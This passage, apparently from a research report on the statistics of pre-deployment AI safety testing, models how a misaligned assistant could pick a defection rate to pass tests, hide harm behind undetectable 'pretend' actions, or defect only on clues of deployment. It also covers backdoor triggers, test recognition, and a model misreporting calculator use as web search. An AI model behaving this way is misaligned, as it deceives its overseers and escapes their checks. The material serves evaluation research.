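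A tester has to repeat an input to estimate its elicitation probability, which some forecasts of failures after release require. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always took its most probable token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Many requests that look safe after one answer therefore seem to have a low but non-zero elicitation probability. Errors by the judge may account for some of the increase, since a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to about 63% of safe requests.

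Repeats are especially useful after a defection. Suppose the tester has seen one and samples 20 more answers to the same input. If that input has an elicitation probability of 10%, the chance of another defection is 88%. If every input has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, the chance is only 0.2%. With 20 more answers, the tester learns whether to look for a cause in the input.

### Families of similar prompts

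Test prompts can also resemble one another without being identical. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates or paraphrase the same request several times. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for such clusters, the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ.

Here k is the average number of answers in a cluster, and ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, which measures how strongly two answers in the same cluster resemble each other. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent answers that would estimate the average equally well.

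*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, gives a typical calculation. Four models answered 120 prompts five times each, which gave 20 answers per prompt and 2,400 in total. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258, or 5.9, and the effective sample size was 407.

For repeated answers to one input, ρ equals the variance of e(x) divided by p(1 − p). It is 0 if all inputs have the same elicitation probability and 1 if defection is fully input-keyed. For the assistant with one risky input in 1,000, ρ is almost exactly 0.1. With 100 answers to each of 100 inputs, the design effect is then 10.9, so the 10,000 answers have an effective sample size of about 920. Bay and Yearick point out that however many answers a tester samples from one prompt, they can never count as more than 1/ρ independent answers,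 which is ten in this case.

The effective sample size gives only an approximate chance of a clean record. In the example, it would take 1,000 independent tests, not 920, to give the 9.5% chance of detection. The design effect describes the variance of an estimated rate, so Kaur treats its use in an upper confidence bound as a rough guide. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each cluster its own defection rate, drawn from a beta distribution.

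The upper bound on the defection rate can depend on how we correct for correlation between prompts. Suppose that AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, and that a model passed them all. The design effect is 3.4, which reduces the 520 prompts to an effective sample of about 153 and raises the bound from 0.57% to 1.9%. The beta-binomial model gives about 1.2%, which is still at least double the uncorrected bound.

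Real benchmarks can lose much more of their effective sample size. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has an average of 45 questions based on each rule. Results on questions from the same rule have a correlation of about 0.9, so the benchmark is worth only about 130 independent questions. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error, which corresponds to an effective sample size of about 1,000.

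These correlations come from tests in which models often succeed and often fail. A tester who sees no defections cannot estimate ρ for defections, because every result is the same. The tester must take ρ from another source or assume the worst case, in which each family counts as one test. With 21 families, the worst case would put the upper bound for the 520 prompts at about 13%.

The worst-case assumption may be too pessimistic for paraphrases. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. Rewording often changed the estimated probability of eliciting a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For Llama 3.1 8B, that probability was about one in 8 million for one question about spreading xenophobia and 28% for its most harmful rewrite. A new wording can therefore reveal a defection that repeating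 the original would almost never produce, but it covers the same topic and may miss a trigger in another.

Kaur also warns that an expert who sends a model 100 prompts, choosing each based on the previous answer, has run one trial rather than 100. A second independent trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

### Agents that work in several steps

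An agent may take hundreds of actions in one session, so a tester could count actions, attempts at a step or whole sessions. In the four-milestone example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, the unit is one attempt at a milestone. The example uses results from a 2024 evaluation in which Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. This record of no successes covers 169 attempts if failures erase the agent's progress, but only 10 if they do not.

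The calculation behind these numbers starts from the highest success rate that the record does not rule out at 97.5% confidence, which is 8.8% per milestone. At that rate, the probability of 40 failures in a row is 0.912⁴⁰, or 2.5%. An agent that loses its progress after every failure needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006. Such a run could end at 166 places in 169 attempts, and 166 times that probability is just under the 1% limit. This bound slightly overstates the risk because it ignores the attempts used up in failed runs. A computer-assisted proof extends the limit from 169 attempts to 185.

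An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes, which don't have to be consecutive. There are 210 ways to choose four attempts out of ten, compared with only seven runs of four in a row. At a success rate of 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the record covers only ten attempts.

The gap widens as the number of attempts grows. To show that an agent has at most a one in 10,000 chance of finishing four milestones within a million attempts, the tester needs about 1,200 clean results if each failure erases all progress and about 16 million if failures erase nothing. If the agent can save its progress once, halfway through, the formula gives about 31,000. In many real tasks, an agent keeps some of its progress after a failure. For instance, an agent that has rented a server usually still has it when the next step fails. A tester who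 assumed a full reset in such a task would claim a much lower risk than the clean results support.

All these figures also assume that an agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in use than it was in the test, a condition Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the *transport assumption*. It is not enough for this to hold on average. Suppose an agent hits on a good plan in 1% of sessions and passes every milestone in them, but passes none in all other sessions. In tests from fresh starts, it would pass each of two milestones 1% of the time. If the attempts were independent, its chance of passing both in two attempts would be 0.01%, but the true probability is 1%, a hundred times higher.

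Correlation therefore harms the tester in two ways. It makes repeated tests less likely to catch at least one defection, and it makes an agent more likely to succeed at every step of a long task. If the milestones could depend on one another in arbitrary ways, the 40 clean results from testing them separately would be no stronger evidence than 40 clean attempts at the whole task.

The calculation also assumes that the agent can reach the goal only by passing every milestone in order. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked an earlier milestone method on ten tasks that agents solved often enough to measure directly. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and sampled each milestone 100 times. The true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on one task when only runs that passed every milestone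 in order counted as successes, and on seven when any correct final answer counted. In the second case, the method consistently underestimated the agent's success rate. They had chosen tasks whose steps depended closely on one another, so the underestimate could be worse for work such as debugging a large program, where an agent can start in many places.

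## Which defection rate is worst for the tester?

A model that defects often will probably fail its tests, and a model that defects extremely rarely may never defect while in use. A model is most likely to pass the tests and then cause harm if its defection rate is somewhere in between. A tester can calculate this worst rate without knowing why the model defects, and the risk at that rate is an upper limit on the risk at any rate. The limit depends on the same assumptions as the earlier sample-size formula, including that the defection rate stays the same after release.

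### A guarantee that holds for every rate

Suppose a developer runs N tests and releases the model only if all of them are clean, and customers then use it M times. If the defection rate is p, the chance that the model passes and then defects at least once is

(1 − p)ᴺ × [1 − (1 − p)ᴹ].

As p rises, the chance of passing falls and the chance of a later defection grows. To find the maximum, write q for 1 − p, so that the expression becomes qᴺ − qᴺ⁺ᴹ. Its derivative is zero when qᴹ = N/(N + M), and substituting this back gives the largest possible chance:

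(N/(N + M))^(N/M) × M/(N + M).

The result depends only on the ratio of tests to uses. The table gives it for a million uses.

| Tests, all clean | Worst defection rate | Largest chance of passing and then defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 145,000 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 217,000 | 94.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 417,000 | 71.5% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1.4 million | 25% |
| 3 million | 1 in 3.5 million | 10.5% |
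| 7 million | 1 in 7.5 million | 4.9% |

With 1,000 tests and a million uses, the guarantee is almost worthless. A model that defects once in 145,000 uses would pass more than 99% of the time and then defect about seven times on average. The highest possible chance that a model passes every test and then defects in use falls to 25% when there are as many tests as uses, and below 5% only when there are about seven times as many tests as uses.

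This 5% is the chance, before any testing, that the model will both pass and later defect. The chance that a model that has already passed will defect is higher. With 7 million tests, a model with the worst rate has a 39% chance of passing and, if it passes, a 12.5% chance of defecting in the next million uses, so its chance of doing both is 4.9%. A developer who rejects one model after another until one passes cannot rely on that figure, because each new model adds another chance of a bad one getting through. The stricter standard derived earlier, 95% confidence that the chance of any defection is below 5%, requires about 58 million tests.

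No useful guarantee about a model that has already passed covers every defection rate. A model that defects in half its uses would almost never pass 1,000 tests, but if it did, it would almost certainly defect soon afterwards. Ruling out such a model requires some prior belief about the rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) looks for the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with an assessor's limited beliefs and test results. That conclusion can be a zero chance of future success, which the paper defends as a sign that the evidence is too weak to exclude the bad case.

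In *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) derived the same formula for ordinary software that runs continuously. They considered a program with one fault, which engineers remove if it causes a failure during testing. After the test, the program has at least a 75% chance of running without failure for as long as the test lasted. They compared this with the 50% that Littlewood and Strigini obtained from a uniform prior, but the 75% includes cases in which the fault was found and removed. If the fault has the worst possible rate and does not appear in the test, the program's chance of running without failure is also 50%.

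Prior knowledge can improve the guarantee considerably. If there is only a 10% chance that the program contains a fault, Bishop and Bloomfield put the worst-case chance of survival at 97.5%. With five faults, that chance falls to 24%, even if engineers repair each one perfectly as soon as it appears. If a fault has to cause two failures before engineers remove it, the test counts as if it were half as long. These results apply only loosely to language models, because retraining may change many behaviours at once.

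### Many small harms or one irreversible harm

The calculation so far treats one defection as being as bad as a thousand. That is reasonable if a single defection would do irreversible harm, for example by leaking a key that protects all of a company's data. If each defection does a small, separate harm, the developer should care more about the expected number, which is

M × p × (1 − p)ᴺ.

This calculation assumes that a model that fails its tests causes no defections after release. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) calculated the corresponding limit for the next use alone. The value of p(1 − p)ᴺ is largest when p = 1/(N + 1), and is always less than 1/(eN), where e is about 2.718. For 1,000 tests and a million uses, the worst rate is therefore one in 1,001, and the expected number of defections is at most 368.

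That rate is about 145 times higher than the worst rate for a single irreversible harm. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that no single set of prior beliefs is the worst case for every measure of harm. An assessor who uses the worst case for one measure to calculate another will be too optimistic. For example, at a rate of one in 1,001, the chance of passing and then defecting at least once is 37%, but the maximum is 99.2%. At one in 145,000, the expected number of defections is about seven, compared with a maximum of 368.

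### When the model adapts its rate

Kovařík and colleagues use a simple game to study a coding assistant whose defection rate depends on the testing it faces. Their earlier calculation, which they call a naive safety case, assumes that a bad assistant defects 1% of the time whatever the company does. A misaligned assistant, one whose goals conflict with the company's, might instead defect at a rate that makes it more likely to pass.

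In the game, the company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant for 10,000 uses only if it sees no defection. The assistant cannot distinguish tests from real uses and remembers nothing from one input to the next, so it must defect at the same rate throughout. Its payoff is 0 if the company does not release it. After release, it receives 1 for each defection and u for each use in which it complies, where u is less than 1. Its expected payoff is

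(1 − p)ᴺ × [p + (1 − p)u] × M.

If compliant uses are worth nothing to the assistant (u = 0), its best rate is 1/(N + 1), or one in 1,001. By Bishop's formula, this is also the worst rate for a developer who counts defections. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it defects about ten times in 10,000 uses. Someone who began with even odds that the assistant was misaligned should still assign that a 27% probability after 1,000 clean tests, compared with less than 1 in 20,000 in the naive safety case.

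More tests would reduce the harm in this example but would hardly improve detection. If the company ran 10,000 tests, the assistant's best defection rate would fall to about one in 10,000 uses, and the assistant would still pass all of them 37% of the time.

The result changes greatly if compliant uses have even a small value to the assistant. Consider an assistant that never defects, and suppose its rate rises to a very small number ε. It gains about ε(1 − u) per use from the occasional defection. But its chance of passing falls by about Nε, which costs it Nεu per use. Defecting is therefore worthwhile only if 1 − u is greater than Nu, which means that u must be less than 1/(N + 1). Below that threshold, the best rate is

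p = 1 − N / [(N + 1)(1 − u)].

For 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses, this gives the following results.

| Value of a compliant use, as a share of a defection's value | Best defection rate | Chance of passing | Defections after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1% | 1 in 92 | 1 in 57,000 | 109 |
| −0.1% | 1 in 501 | 14% | 20 |
| 0 | 1 in 1,001 | 37% | 10 |
| 0.05% | 1 in 2,003 | 61% | 5 |
| 0.1% or more | never defects | 100% | 0 |

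A change of about one percentage point in the value of compliance is enough to turn an assistant that almost always fails into one that never defects. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024), the working paper behind this version of the game, describes two effects of testing. It *screens* misaligned models by catching some of them, and *disciplines* the rest by giving them a reason to behave well. The paper proves that if the model would rather not be released than be released and comply, more tests always improve screening, and the chance of passing approaches zero. If the model would rather be released and comply, enough tests can make it comply every time. When a defection is worth as much to the model as 1,000 compliant uses, 999 tests are enough.

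A fully disciplined model would pass every test, so its clean record would provide no evidence that it was aligned. The company would be protected only while the model kept treating each real use as a possible test. It is also unclear what value of u, if any, would describe a language model. Kovařík and colleagues require only that the model behave as if it were pursuing a goal, but a developer who does not know that goal cannot tell which row of the table applies.

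A model that gains only from its first successful defection would do best with a lower defection rate. With 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses, that rate is one in 4,170. The model would pass 79% of the time, and its overall chance of passing and then defecting would be 72%. The company would need about 70,000 tests to bring that chance below 5%. Valuing compliance enough could still deter this model completely, but by the same reasoning as before, each compliant use would have to be worth at least a thousandth as much to the model as the single harm. That seems much less likely if the harm would achieve everything the model was aiming for.

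The game also assumes that the company notices every defection. Kovařík and colleagues consider adding a third action, called *pretend*, which serves a misaligned model's goals somewhat less well than open defection but carries no risk of detection. The model would then never comply, because pretending has a higher payoff and the tester can't distinguish it from complying. Substituting the value of pretending for u shows that the model will never defect openly if pretending is worth at least 1/(N + 1) of a defection. The tests will then be clean even though the model does hidden harm in every use.

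A model may also face many kinds of task. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies similar games in which a misaligned agent receives 10 for a bad action and 1 for a good one. With a single kind of task, repeated testing makes the agent act well most or all of the time. By the formula above, nine tests would be enough to eliminate defection. With several kinds, an agent may behave well on one to reach another where it can misbehave, so good behaviour on one kind may not carry over to the others.

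### When the model gets occasional clues

A model that always knows whether it is being tested can behave well in tests and badly otherwise, as Volkswagen's cars did. In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) simulated an agent that knew when its evaluation would end. It performed 50 tasks, each scored from 0 to 90 for danger, and failed if its total reached a threshold. With a threshold of 200, it had to average less than 4 per task to pass. After release, it would always take its most dangerous action, which scored 78.4 on average, about twenty times that limit. With a threshold of 1,000, it acted dangerously for the first five to ten tasks and then mostly held back.

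More realistically, a model might only occasionally be sure whether it is being tested or deployed. Kovařík and colleagues consider a model that receives either conclusive evidence of which it is or no information at all. It should comply when it knows that it is being tested and defect when it knows that it is deployed. When it has no information, its best behaviour depends on how common the conclusive evidence is.

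Suppose that one real use in 1,000 contains a clue revealing that the model has been released, that tests contain no such clues, and that compliant uses are worth nothing to the model. Without such clues, the model could gain from being released only by risking defection in tests. With them, according to a formula proved by Chen and colleagues, it should comply on every input that contains no clue. It would then pass all 1,000 tests and defect about ten times in 10,000 real uses. It would also pass 100,000 tests and defect just as often after release, because none of the tests would contain a clue. If one real use in 100 contained a clue, it would defect about 100 times in 10,000 uses.

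If the model recognises clues in 90% of the tests and in none of the real uses, the 1,000 tests count as only about 100. Its best rate on inputs without clues is then one in 100. It still has a 37% chance of passing, but if it passes, it defects about 100 times in 10,000 uses instead of ten. If it recognised 99.9% of the tests, it would defect whenever it saw no clue. It would still pass 37% of the time and then defect in all 10,000 uses. Adding tests helps in this case, but only if the model fails to recognise some of them.

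Chen and colleagues also prove that enough tests will catch almost every misaligned model if every observation the model could make after release also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. This holds even if the clues are fairly accurate, as long as being released and complying is worse for the model than not being released. For the result to apply, tests must therefore sometimes include evidence that the model has been released. A tester could try to forge this evidence, but would first have to know what the model treats as proof, and language models already recognise some tests.

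Kovařík and colleagues warn against applying conclusions about these simple games to real systems. In the game with indistinguishable tests, a large enough test set can make the harm as small as desired. This would not hold if the model could cause harm that the judge missed, or could sometimes be certain that it had been released. They describe the games as basic illustrations and call for game models that include the cost of testing and base their assumptions on experiments. Chen and colleagues add that actions are much easier to judge reliably in some tasks, such as writing a mathematical proof, than in work that involves long-term planning.

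### Inspection games

Game theorists have long studied similar problems in arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion as *inspection games*, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to catch someone who has an incentive to break the rules. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends Melvin Dresher's classic version, in which the inspector has fewer inspections than periods to inspect and the other player can count how many inspections remain.

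Suppose there is one inspection for two days, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from an undetected violation. The inspector's best strategy is to inspect on the first day with probability one third. Someone who breaks the rules that day gains 1 with probability two thirds and loses 1 with probability one third, for an average gain of one third. Waiting gives the same average, because there is a one-third chance that the inspector has used up the inspection and the second day is safe. In the coding assistant game, however, all the inspections happen before release, although a company could also audit the model afterwards.

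Violations can also build on one another. Von Stengel's example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the largest reward comes when the thief has enough for a bomb. In that game, the inspector's best schedule does not depend on the rewards if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. For a developer testing a model before release, however, the number of tests needed does depend on whether the main concern is many small harms or one large one.

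If an inspector can commit to a random schedule, the other player obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. Chen and colleagues find that a company could similarly test a model that remembers earlier tests by committing to a random number of them. Without that commitment, testing such a model is useless in their game. The model would defect at the last point where release was possible, so an initially suspicious company would never want to release it there. If the model cannot remember earlier tests, testing works even without commitment.

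Harsher penalties do not necessarily improve behaviour either. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies the "paradox of penalties" to AI oversight. When the penalty for misbehaviour rises, the auditor can check less often, and in equilibrium the rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs. In laboratory experiments with people, higher penalties did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts. The paper therefore evaluates the behaviour that AI systems learn instead of relying on the equilibrium formula.

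## What if the misbehaviour depends on features the tests lack?

If a model never defects in testing, testers can put an upper bound on how often it defects on inputs like those in the tests. If users send different inputs after release, the defection rate may be much higher, even if the model hasn't adjusted its rate to the testing it expects. How much higher it can be depends on how much rarer the dangerous inputs were in testing than after release.

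### From the test mix to the deployment mix

Write T(x) for the probability of input x in testing and D(x) for its probability after release. With e(x) as the elicitation probability, the two defection rates are

p_test = Σ T(x) · e(x) and p_dep = Σ D(x) · e(x).

Suppose no input is more than W times as likely after release as it was in testing, so that D(x) ≤ W · T(x) for every x. Replacing D(x) with W · T(x) in the second sum can only increase it, which gives

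p_dep ≤ W · p_test.

Multiplying any upper bound on the test rate by W therefore gives an upper bound on the deployment rate, so the rule of three becomes 3W/n instead of 3/n.

For example, suppose the coding assistant passes 29,956 tests, which gives an upper bound of one in 10,000 on its defection rate in the test distribution. Payroll prompts make up one in 1,000 of the tests but one in 50 of the uses after release, and the two mixes are otherwise alike. W is then 20, so the bound after release rises to one in 500, or from 100 defections in a million uses to 2,000. An assistant that defects on 10% of payroll prompts and on nothing else would reach this bound. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 after release, the developer would need about 600,000 tests without a defection from the same mix, or 30,000 from a mix in which payroll prompts make up one in 50.

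Because W is the largest ratio for any input, one under-tested kind of prompt can determine the bound even if the tests match deployment in every other way. Drawing half of the tests from the deployment distribution ensures that W cannot exceed 2, whatever the other half contains.

Srivastava instead measures the gap by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs. The two defection rates can differ by no more than this distance. In the payroll example it is 1.9 percentage points, so the bound after release would be about 1.9%, almost ten times looser than the one from W. This measure is of little use for rare defections, because the defection rate after release could be 100 times higher than one in 10,000 even if the two mixes differed by just 1%.

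If an input can occur after release but never in tests, no finite W exists. Suppose 1% of uses involve a software library that came out after testing ended. An assistant that defects whenever it sees this library would pass any number of tests and then defect 10,000 times in a million uses. Only the share of such uses limits the harm, and that share can't be estimated from the test results.

### Two models that pass the same tests

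Srivastava proves that this problem limits every method of estimating risk from test results, however sophisticated. The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically unless the input contains a trigger. It uses these quantities:

- m is the number of tests, which the tester draws independently from the test distribution.
- ε is an upper limit on the chance that a test input contains the trigger.
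- δ is a lower limit on the chance that an input after release contains it.
- ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the unsafe model's outputs without and with the trigger.
- L is the difference between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁.

The tester wants to estimate the average harm per use after release. For at least one of the two models, the expected error of any estimate is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

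The safe model's average harm after release is ℓ₀, and the unsafe model's is at least ℓ₀ + δL, so the two averages differ by at least δL. Each test lacks the trigger with probability at least 1 − ε, and all m tests lack it with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ. When that happens, the results are equally probable under both models, so the tester cannot use them to tell which model is being tested.

We can let a coin toss decide which model the tester receives, and treat an estimate as a verdict of "unsafe" if it is above the midpoint between the two correct answers and "safe" otherwise. If no trigger appeared, the verdict is wrong half the time, so overall it is wrong with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ/2. When the verdict is wrong, the estimate is on the wrong side of the midpoint, so it is off by at least δL/2. Multiplying this error by the probability of a wrong verdict gives the bound. The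 bound applies to the average over the two models, so the expected error for at least one of them must be that large.

This argument is a version of the statistician Lucien Le Cam's two-point method. Its constant could be one half instead of one quarter. When the test results are the same for both models, any single estimate's errors for the two add up to at least δL, so their average is at least δL/2.

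Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in 100,000 but in 1% of uses, and harm is 1 for a defection and 0 otherwise. The safe model's defection rate is 0 and the unsafe model's is 1%. After 1,000 tests, any estimate has an expected error of at least 0.25 percentage points for one of the two models, which is 25 times the coding assistant's defection rate. After 300,000 tests, this minimum falls to about 0.012 points because the trigger has probably appeared by then. If the trigger cannot appear in tests (ε = 0), the minimum stays at 0.25 points however many tests the developer runs.

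A tester who chooses each question in light of earlier answers gains nothing against Srivastava's hash-function rule, under which every new question has the same chance ε of hitting a defection. With m questions, the expected error in the worst case is at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

For 1,000 questions and a rate of one in 10,000, this is 0.00225 percentage points, or more than a fifth of the rate. The formula contains ε instead of δ because the rule's scattered defections are, on average, as common after release as in tests.

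### Cryptographic triggers

A trigger can be almost impossible to guess in testing but common after release if whoever sends the inputs knows a secret. Srivastava builds such a case from a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute forwards but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. The unsafe model defects only when two parts of an input match under this function. Someone with the key can make every input after release match, so δ is 1. If the match is 128 bits long, each random guess by a tester without the key has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of matching. If such functions exist, no tester with realistic computing power can distinguish the safe model from the unsafe one noticeably better than chance.

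The proof requires that the tester cannot compute the function, even forwards. A tester who could compute it would choose one part of the input, calculate the other and trigger the defection immediately. The result therefore applies when the tester sees only outputs and a saboteur deliberately sends the triggers, since ordinary users would never hit one by chance.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest supplier can hide a backdoor from a customer's queries. Their proof uses digital signatures, which anyone with the public key can check but only the holder of the secret key can produce. The supplier can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives whatever answer the supplier wants. Seeing some of these altered inputs doesn't help anyone else make new ones, and the backdoor can survive further training by the customer.

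Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result for two simple kinds of neural network. A supplier who tampers only with the random numbers used in training can hide a backdoor even from a customer who has the finished weights and all the training data. These proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems, such as finding short vectors in a lattice. One remedy is for the customer to supply the random numbers and have the supplier prove that the training followed the agreed procedure. Producing that proof would take much more computation than the training itself, and the remedy works less well if the customer also relies on the supplier's expertise.

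The two proofs rule out a general method that certifies every possible model from its outputs alone. Neither is evidence that ordinary training produces hidden triggers. Srivastava constructs worst-case models and states that typical trained models need not behave like them. Goldwasser and colleagues assume a malicious trainer, and their stronger result does not cover language models.

In earlier experiments, researchers trained triggers into language models by adding examples to the training data, and Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that the triggered behaviour could survive safety training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a trigger cannot have cryptographic protection if it enters a model only through the labels on training examples. A training procedure that installs such a trigger must learn it from the labelled examples, so a defender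 with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the trigger about equally well. An attacker cannot install a trigger this way if it is too hard to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's model applied a learnable rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender's model recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was designed to be hard to learn, both models' accuracy stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

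However, the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, and a tester who has seen no defections has none. In one experiment, the defender instead used a search method on the model's weights to find likely triggers. This worked well when the trigger combined up to eight pieces of text but mostly failed when it combined ten. Kaneko's result would help an investigator who has already seen defections, but it does not reduce the number of tests needed to find the first one.

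### How often do models recognise tests?

Tests may also lack features that are present in real use. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, borrows the term *defeat device* from vehicle-emissions law and applies it to models. A defeat device has three parts: a feature that distinguishes tests from real use, an undeclared change in behaviour that depends on the feature, and a better score in tests as a result. The definition does not require intent, and it excludes a model that openly refuses a request because the request looks like a test. In Volkswagen's case, independent researchers discovered the gap between test and real-world emissions by measuring emissions on the road.

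Language models can often distinguish tests from real conversations when asked. Ferrara cites a 2025 experiment by Needham and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They gave a fresh copy of the model complete transcripts and asked it to label each one as a test or as real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how others will grade or oversee it.

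| Measure | Traditional tests | Real ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript labelled as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning contained a statement that it was being tested | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning contained metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The labels seemed to depend mainly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions. Suppose a model misbehaved only on inputs whose transcripts would not be labelled "test". In the most favourable group of tests, 1.1% of transcripts did not receive that label, compared with 94.6% of transcripts from real use, so W would be at least 86. The 30,000 clean tests that rule out a rate of one in 10,000 would then rule out only rates above 0.86%. If every test received the label, the tests would rule out nothing. This is an extreme case, because a model that can label a finished transcript may not recognise a test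 while taking it.

Later models have referred to testing more often in their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found such statements in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at Astra's maximum setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The trend is not uniform, however. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that statements about testing were about as common in most of the safety tests as in ordinary use.

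A model may recognise a test even when few of its answers show it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a signal inside six open models that separated benchmark prompts from real chats. At the best layer, the signal scored above 0.7 for every model, on the same scale as Gemini's 0.83. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to 1,000 test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal was a weak predictor of which answers would contain one. The signal may partly reflect differences in topic and style, since the real chats and the benchmark prompts came from different collections. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested, and that this awareness did not always appear in its reasoning.

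Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a study of language models controlling robots, found signs that models suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of longer ones in which the model's reasoning was visible. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful, or the scenes that looked most artificial may also have contained the most obvious hazards. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusal might be the correct answer to a simulated test but then carried out the unsafe instruction.

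Experiments that change the model's beliefs about the test, such as the UK AI Security Institute's replays of a real incident, can help separate these explanations. Researchers can also directly alter the model's internal signal that it is being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem found that such changes affected how readily models complied with harmful requests, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 showed more of this awareness than earlier models, but that it had only modest effects on behaviour.

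### Tests built from real use

Developers can build tests from real conversations, which makes the tests harder to recognise and more like real use. Williams and colleagues take a past ChatGPT conversation, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and for GPT-5.4 they fixed their predictions before looking at the results from real use.

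GPT-5.2 found these replays much harder to recognise than traditional tests. All three measures of recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use, so GPT-5.2 labelled at most about 14% of the replays as tests. For a model that defects only when its transcript is not labelled a test, W would be at most about 1.1, compared with at least 86 for the traditional tests.

The predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods measured, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replays predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. However, nine of GPT-5.4's 20 rates had changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and assuming that every rate would stay the same from the previous model was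 about as accurate overall as the replays.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Testers therefore need to match the tools and software around the model as well as the users' messages.

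This is harder for agents, because a replay cannot safely let an unreleased model change real files or send real messages. In a trial on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another language model simulated the tools' responses. A judge saw pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and other aids, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

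OpenAI used this method on 54,218 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of testing in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76%, but those sessions came from several models, so the comparison is not direct. Still, Astra may have recognised some replays as artificial. The judge mistook Astra's replays for the real sessions 42.6% of the time.

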